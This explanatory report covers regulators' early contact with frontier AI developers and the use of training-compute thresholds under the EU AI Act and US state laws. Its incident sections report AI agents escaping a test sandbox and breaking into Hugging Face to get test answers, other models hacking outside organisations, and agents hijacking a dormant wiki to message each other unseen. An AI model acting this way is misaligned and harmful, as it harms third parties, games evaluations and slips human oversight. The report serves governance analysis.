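# Early engagement between regulators and frontier AI developers, and compute thresholds as triggers for legal duties

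## How frontier models are developed and who oversees them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Early engagement is contact between the developer of such a model and a public authority before the model's release. Some places require this contact by law, while in others developers agree to it voluntarily. Some laws also set a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, combines the two by requiring a developer whose model will cross the threshold to tell the European Commission, sometimes before training ends. California and New York have compute thresholds in their own AI laws. The US federal government and the United Kingdom mostly rely on voluntary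 testing.

### The stages of development

A developer starts work on a new model by planning its size, the amount of training data and the number of chips needed. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the developer has to buy them, rent them or set aside some of its own well in advance. One of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, says that training involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources" and that developers can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, should estimate the total compute before the main run begins.

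Before committing chips to a full-size model, researchers train many small ones to compare designs, data mixes and settings at a fraction of the cost. They also fit curves that relate a model's performance to its size and training compute, then extend these curves to forecast how the full-size model will perform. The forecasts are better at predicting average error than whether a particular skill will appear. The Commission still accepts them as evidence. A provider who thinks an unfinished model should be exempt from the strictest rules may submit predicted benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses".

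The next step is the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A program feeds it a passage of text, the model predicts the next fragment, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment slightly more likely. This happens over trillions of fragments. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the correct fragment is already in the text. Engineers call this self-supervision. The European Commission treats the start of this run as the start of the model's lifecycle, so the small experiments before it fall outside the lifecycle.

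A pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Much of a current model's skill at coding and mathematics comes from this stage, which can itself use a lot of compute. Developers also make variants through distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), quantisation (storing the parameters with less precision) or merging the weights of several models.

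The European Commission concedes that these techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore counts everything the same provider does to a model following the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model. This means the provider has to update the model's documentation after each change and, for the most advanced models, keep assessing the risks. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

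Developers evaluate models throughout this process. They score the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and have people attack it to find out, for instance, whether it will help with a cyberattack. They can also save intermediate copies during pre-training and test those. EU law requires evaluation for the most advanced models, and the Commission suggests more thorough rounds at intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Government testers usually become involved only when a nearly final version exists.

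Companies commonly use a model internally, for example to write code or help with research, before releasing it to the public. EU law is less clear about this internal deployment than about release. Many of the Act's duties depend on "placing on the market", meaning the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission reads the phrase widely, to include using a model in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is not obvious from the text how that exclusion fits with a lifecycle that begins on the first day of pre-training, or with a duty to notify during training.

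A developer may release a model through an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests), build it into a product or publish its weights for download. The developer can still change or withdraw a model offered through an API, but nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded.

### What a FLOP is

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. Laws write these totals as powers of ten, which makes the gaps look smaller than they are. For example, 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23.

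The scale is easier to understand in terms of chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and an actual training run might achieve 40% of that rate. The table uses those figures and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | H100 chips needed to finish in about a month | Chip rental | Where the number appears |
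|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | $140,000 | The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | $14 million | The AI Act's presumption that a model has systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | $140 million | The definitions of a frontier model in California and New York |

The rental column excludes the cost of experiments, data and salaries, and newer chips do the same work faster. For comparison, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

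The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because a one-billion-parameter model takes about that much compute when its developer trains it on plenty of data. Its eight reference models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, as the trade news site PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission had proposed a lower figure during its public consultation, but raised it because several of the smaller models used to set that figure came from academic groups and research non-profits. It considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

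To count as general-purpose under the Commission's test, a model must meet a compute threshold and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria still does not count if it can only do a narrow set of tasks. For example, a system that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only models the weather is out of scope even at 10^24 FLOP. However, a model below 10^23 FLOP does count if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

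The 10^25 figure identifies a much smaller group, the models with systemic risk. The Act defines these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and whose failures or misuse could cause damage across the EU. Their providers have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks.

### The public bodies

The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, which has the exclusive right to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities in the member states supervise much of the rest of the Act, but they must ask the AI Office to request a model's technical documentation. The Commission's page about the office lists powers to evaluate models, request information and corrective measures from providers, and impose sanctions. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, as PPC Land noted in *EU clarifies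 AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Providers' duties under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and border control. The amendment did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms.

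The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found its earlier approach very cooperative. According to his *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office assumed in its requests that providers had used the first year to check whether the rules applied to them and to draw up their documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

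The office may not have enough people to check the answers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of them work on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute.

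The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, works on measurement methods and advises other parts of government. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or hold back a release.

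The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its technical staff test frontier models and publish research on them, but they need developers' consent to access models before release.

In the United States, the laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and allows the Attorney General to sue those who break the law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The state's Attorney General enforces that law, which also provides for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A state attorney general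 seeks penalties in court after a suspected breach, whereas the AI Office can question a provider, evaluate its model and propose a fine within the Commission.

### The Commission's guidelines

The AI Act leaves many practical questions open, such as when a model's lifecycle begins, and the European Commission addressed many of them in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to basing enforcement on its own interpretation, so a provider who departs from the guidelines should expect to defend that choice.

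The guidelines cover who has duties and when. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out measures providers can use to show they meet those duties. Neither has the legal weight of a harmonised standard, a technical standard that creates a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet asked for any such standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

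The July 2025 text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the one to use. The law firm Mayer Brown gives two later dates of issue, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, in different passages of *EU AI Act News* (2026), but the Commission's records support neither. The Commission approved the content of a draft on 18 July 2025, after a month of public consultation and a presentation to the member states. The guidelines' download page carries the same date, offers the text in all 24 official languages, and listed no later version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's description closely follows the wording of the Commission's policy page, so the April date may come from an update to a web page. The Commission has said that it will revise the guidelines as the technology and the market change.

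## Why regulators want contact before a model is released

Governments let companies sell most software without asking about it first, and step in if something goes wrong. Five arguments support earlier contact with frontier developers: a model can do harm before release, some releases are irreversible, testing takes time, developers know far more than governments about what is coming, and early questions may help a developer avoid a delay at launch. The evidence is much stronger for some of these arguments than for others.

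### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on an unreleased model. They escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

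Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its own models had caused it. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has access to it, but not that a regulator would have prevented the harm. OpenAI did not expect its agents to escape, and an official who had met the company a month earlier might not have expected it either. Early contact could at least have prompted the official to ask how strong the test's isolation was, who was watching and how quickly staff could stop the agents. The AI Office asked developers about this only afterwards. Its first formal requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

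The damage was limited, with little financial loss and no injuries. In The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, attributed this to luck and said, "We can’t rely on luck in the future."

An unreleased model can also cause harm if it is stolen. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The weights are worth stealing as soon as a capable version exists on the developer's servers, so a security check at launch comes late. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, considered several requirements that a government might add to basic reporting. They thought security against model theft was perhaps the closest to being ready, because standards for protecting other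 software already existed.

Developers also use their newest models themselves. Arnold and Llerena expect these internal models to be more capable than the public ones most of the time, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. They think this gap may grow as developers use AI to speed up their research. A regulator that waits for release would miss all of this internal use, and would never hear about a model the company kept for itself.

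### What developers know and governments do not

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that the EU learned "from a corporate blog" that an agent had compromised another company's systems in the Hugging Face breach.

According to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials about their incidents by August. It is unclear whether the office heard before the public did. Either way, the EU had no way to learn of the breach on its own and depended on what others chose to tell it.

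Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues described this imbalance well before July, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that the risks are poorly understood and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules for them. They conclude from this that lawmakers should begin with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them and add specific rules over time. This approach requires regular contact between regulators and developers, so that regulators can see the practices they are judging.

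*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. It lists security practices and testing before deployment among the areas where outsiders lack information. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and independent parties check it.

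Toner and Fist proposed a government registry of planned and completed frontier models. Developers would report the training compute, key facts about the data and design, test results and security practices. The registry would also give the government a reason to hire people who understand such information. They hoped it would act as a "seed crystal" for a more capable regulator.

Regulators' ignorance is a strong argument for early contact, but contact reduces that ignorance only if developers answer fully. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according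 to a Euronews report cited by Constantin. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an incident.

A developer can also fail to notice what its models are doing. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages between themselves, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. New frontier models may also be harder to monitor. Uuk notes that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports of this.

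### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report any serious incident promptly to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covered the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

Much of the dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. When an agent escapes from a contained test into real systems, it is not clear which kind of testing that is. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn’t apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service if it escapes during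 development.

A Commission official took a different view in the same report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

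Whether OpenAI had to report the breach also depends on which model caused it. The duty to report begins when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been available already, since developers were ranking it against rival models that month. The Commission treats a provider's changes to a model as part of the same model, so it could argue that the version OpenAI tested without its usual safeguards was still GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would then have had to report because of Sol, even if the duty did not cover the research model. This reading of the Act is plausible but not settled.

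Even for a model on the market, the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The Code of Practice is more specific. It gives its signatories, who include OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These categories cover a break-in at another company more clearly than strange behaviour that causes no measurable damage, and reporting has varied in practice. OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki, where its agents stole nothing, although the Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI filed no formal report about the RubyGems episode, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company.

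US state laws may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face breach. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Arnold and Llerena explain that three require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer was not running a test designed to produce it. They doubt that the breach met all the conditions. They also object that checking the conditions requires the kind of information a report is supposed to provide.

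Developers report incidents only after they happen. On the Commission's reading, the Act also became enforceable only once the agents had escaped, so the duty to report could not have put the AI Office in touch with OpenAI before the test.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

A regulator that finds a serious problem in a model behind an API can press the developer to change or withdraw it. The developer can't change or withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a regulator's advice on an open-weight model can't make much difference after the weights are published.

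The argument matters because a company can publish the weights of a model that competes with the best closed ones. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Next Web reported that developers ranked it above both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in a blind comparison of coding ability. That result concerns coding and does not show that Kimi K3 is dangerous.

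Irreversibility matters more when a model could do more harm. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "potentially irreversible harms" from powerful AI without proper safeguards, and add that experts disagree about how probable they are. For a model of modest ability, permanent availability does little harm and lets other researchers study and adapt the model. The case for early contact is therefore strongest for a small group of very capable models whose developers intend to publish the weights. However, the AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models, so a developer may listen to the AI Office's concerns and publish anyway.

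### Time for testing and repair

An authority that wants to evaluate a model must agree on access with the developer, find qualified people, run the tests and discuss the results. The developer may then need to retrain the model or build new safeguards. If this work begins on launch day, the public will be using the model while it is done. Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point after the July breach, saying companies should take "preventive action, not merely corrective action after harm has occurred".

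According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an EU implementing act in force since 10 August 2026 covers how providers must give the Commission technical access to a model for such evaluations and how the Commission selects independent experts. The procedure makes access more orderly, but each step takes time.

The EU's dealings with Anthropic over its Mythos model show how long access can take. Brussels sought access for months before the company agreed in June 2026, as The Next Web reported. At one stage the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, and its spokesperson still could not say whether access would follow, according to The Decoder. Mythos is good evidence that an authority should start early. It is also evidence that a developer can talk to an authority for a long time without letting it test anything. (The Commission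 did not yet have its enforcement powers at that time.)

Linking tests to a launch date also encourages everyone to hurry. Arnold and Llerena mention that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has argued for periodic reports instead. A developer would describe its most capable models every few months, whether or not it planned to release one. This would give an authority time to prepare and would cover internal models too.

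### Fewer delays at launch

Regulators also present early contact as a service to developers, because laws such as the AI Act are worded broadly and leave providers to work out much of how to assess and reduce risks. Schuett and colleagues point out that broad principles give companies less certainty than specific rules. A developer that learns during training that the AI Office expects a particular evaluation can fit it into the schedule, but if it only learns this at launch, it may have to postpone the release or defend its decision later.

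This is the least well supported of the five arguments. The EU does not approve general-purpose models before release, so early contact cannot speed up approval. Any saving comes from avoiding a later dispute, an order to change the model or a fine, and avoided events are hard to count. The larger providers' reluctance to share information in early 2026 suggests that they saw little benefit. That may have changed in August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them.

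### Objections and replies

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until training ends, and sometimes not until people have tested it for weeks. An early conversation could alarm officials about abilities that never appear, or reassure them about a model that turns out to be dangerous. This is a good reason not to base strict duties on forecasts. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that it was too soon for the law to prescribe particular evaluations, because experts had not agreed on which ones to use.

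The objection has less force against simply sharing information. A developer knows how much compute it has reserved, what tests it plans and how it protects the weights, even when it cannot predict the model's abilities, and it can correct its forecasts as results come in. OpenAI had a working model in July and still did not foresee what its agents would do. An authority that waits for certainty about a model's behaviour may therefore wait until after an accident.

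Another worry is that early duties would burden research that never leads to a product. Developers train many models and abandon most of them, so reporting on each one would waste researchers' and officials' time. Toner and Fist warned that heavy duties might also push developers to arrange their work so that the rules don't apply. The AI Act's research exemption partly addresses the worry about burdening research.

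Supporters of early contact reply that the duties can be few and apply only to the largest projects. In 2023 the most compute-intensive models already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a short report would have added very little to the cost. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice after an incident and provide the details once they have dealt with it. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report whatever its assessments find otherwise has a reason to carry out fewer. Unreleased models can also cause harm. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to a model it had not released.

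Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. Details of a model's design are valuable to competitors, and details of its security to attackers. Access to the model itself is even more sensitive. When the Commission was discussing Mythos, a Politico journalist asked what safeguards it was preparing, since the access could itself become a security risk. The Decoder described the question as unresolved.

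The EU's implementing act contains rules on confidential information, and the independent experts on the Commission's Scientific Panel sign a declaration of confidentiality. These measures help deter leaks but cannot undo them, so it is safer for an authority to hold less information. Compute totals, planned dates and summaries of test results are useful without the weights, and evaluators can often test a model on the developer's own servers. Limiting what authorities hold is in some tension with another of Arnold and Llerena's proposals, that governments share more of what they learn with one another. The AI Act allows the Commission to share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, which makes the information more useful but also creates more places where it could leak.

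Early contact may also bring officials too close to the companies. Toner and Fist mention regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises, as a general risk for frontier AI rules. Private meetings with a handful of large developers seem likely to increase that risk, especially if officials have few other sources of technical knowledge. Independent experts are one such source. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's members criticized the leading developers' security and safety practices and were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

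## Why training compute is used as a trigger, and what it misses

A regulator that wants to hear from developers early has to choose whom to contact before anyone knows what the new models can do. By then a developer has usually decided how much compute to use, which gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, break this reasoning into three steps: models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each step is only a correlation, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they still consider it the best available way to pick out models for closer attention.

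### From compute to prediction error

Researchers call a model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text the loss, and they usually measure it on text the model has not seen. They then fit equations, known as scaling laws, to the results of many training runs. A simple scaling law has this form:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that remains at any amount of compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A and α from the training runs. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the avoidable loss, L − E, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left.

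Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so a developer can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow at the same rate. A developer with a hundred times the compute would use ten times the parameters and ten times the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the newer rule reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten across much of the range developers use.

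The link between training compute and loss is the strongest step of the argument. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes it as relatively smooth and consistent. But this kind of relationship, called a scaling law, holds for models trained with the same algorithms and similar data. A legal threshold applies to models from different companies and years, whose algorithms and data vary a great deal.

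### From prediction error to ability and risk

Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for an answer that is close but wrong. Even so, regulators often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether code for a cyberattack works.

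Averages over many tests are easier to predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper compares models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. So compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general ability, but a poor guide to whether it has a specific dangerous ability.

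That makes it hard to justify any particular threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that neither the EU nor the US explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. She also lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons show how much performance depends on how a model is trained. They are strong evidence against regulating by size but weaker evidence against regulating by compute, because a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of data.

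The last step, from ability to risk, is the least certain. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, argues that risk also depends on the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the developer's safety work. It contrasts compute thresholds with those doctors use for low birth weight, which has a direct and well-established link to harm.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They note that a model's danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Greater capability can reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. But more people rely on a more capable model, so the mistakes it makes may matter more. Heim and Koessler think there is too little data to say which effect is larger.

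### Why compute is convenient for lawmakers

Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. Benchmarks go out of date as models reach the top scores, but 10^25 operations will be the same quantity in ten years. The number is not perfectly objective, since laws leave room for disagreement about what to count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also notes that companies may not track the exact total.

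A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a law can impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights. Some other possible triggers, such as the number of users, are known only after release.

Most small developers stay below the threshold because training is expensive. Chip rental alone costs about $14 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP. This barrier weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the same run would cost about a fifth as much after five years. Partly for that reason, the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

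Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking a model's abilities requires access to the model. The cloud check is less useful for a developer that owns its data centres.

A developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, so a fixed compute threshold is harder to evade. Developers still have the incentive to stay under it that Toner and Fist warned about.

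### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They allow for a few immediate precautions, such as securing the weights, as long as the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary.

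Other laws use simple numbers in the same way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. The user count determines who must do the assessment, but is little help in deciding what the platform should change.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

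Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three because they concern the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on the estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most of their decisions on the capability thresholds. They would use compute only to choose which models to examine.

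Without such a filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics of thresholds, argues that only the largest companies could afford this, and that most of the tests would be wasted on models that were very unlikely to be dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm when the duty is only to register a model. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork.

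These are good replies to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. They do not address dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the testing stage. Recent changes in how developers build and run models have made this problem worse.

### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates from this comparison that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

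Broader estimates of how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Ho and colleagues found a sixfold fall each year, and the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, an AI safety non-profit.

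| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to need only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 3-fold | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at the most capable models of each period and left out distilled ones. MIRI looked at the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability, which gives more weight to developers who are catching up. MIRI's 60-fold figure also depends on the author's subjective weights, and the median across levels is 16-fold.

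The data are also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few models have results on the same tests over a long period. In the Ho study, the Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Anson Ho, who led that study, also wrote the 2026 Epoch AI article, so the sixfold and tenfold figures are not independent. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

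Even the lower estimates matter for a fixed threshold. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen sixfold a year since 2023, a developer in 2026 could match it with about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That may not be alarming for GPT-4, because people have used models of that ability for years. It would be more serious if a newer model had a dangerous ability that smaller developers could soon reproduce.

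Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest developers also benefit from better algorithms, so new abilities should still appear first in models that use a lot of compute. To test whether efficiency gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, the design behind current language models, and compared them with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Most later improvements to the transformer each made less than a twofold difference, and their benefit did not grow with scale.

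They extrapolate to the scale of models in 2023 and attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with the most compute more than it has helped smaller ones.

This supports using compute to find the frontier, but it relies on extrapolating from experiments that stopped at about 10^18 FLOP to models a hundred thousand times larger. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the recent gains. Distillation is one such improvement. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's ability and needed only 3% of its training compute. A developer can therefore reproduce much of what a model above the threshold can do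 without crossing the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that it takes less than a year for frontier abilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer. A threshold may alert a regulator to a new ability, but it cannot stop that ability from spreading. By this estimate, the regulator has little time to prepare defences.

### Compute spent on answering

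Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them work longer on each question. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step takes compute, known as inference compute. A training threshold does not count inference compute used to answer users' questions.

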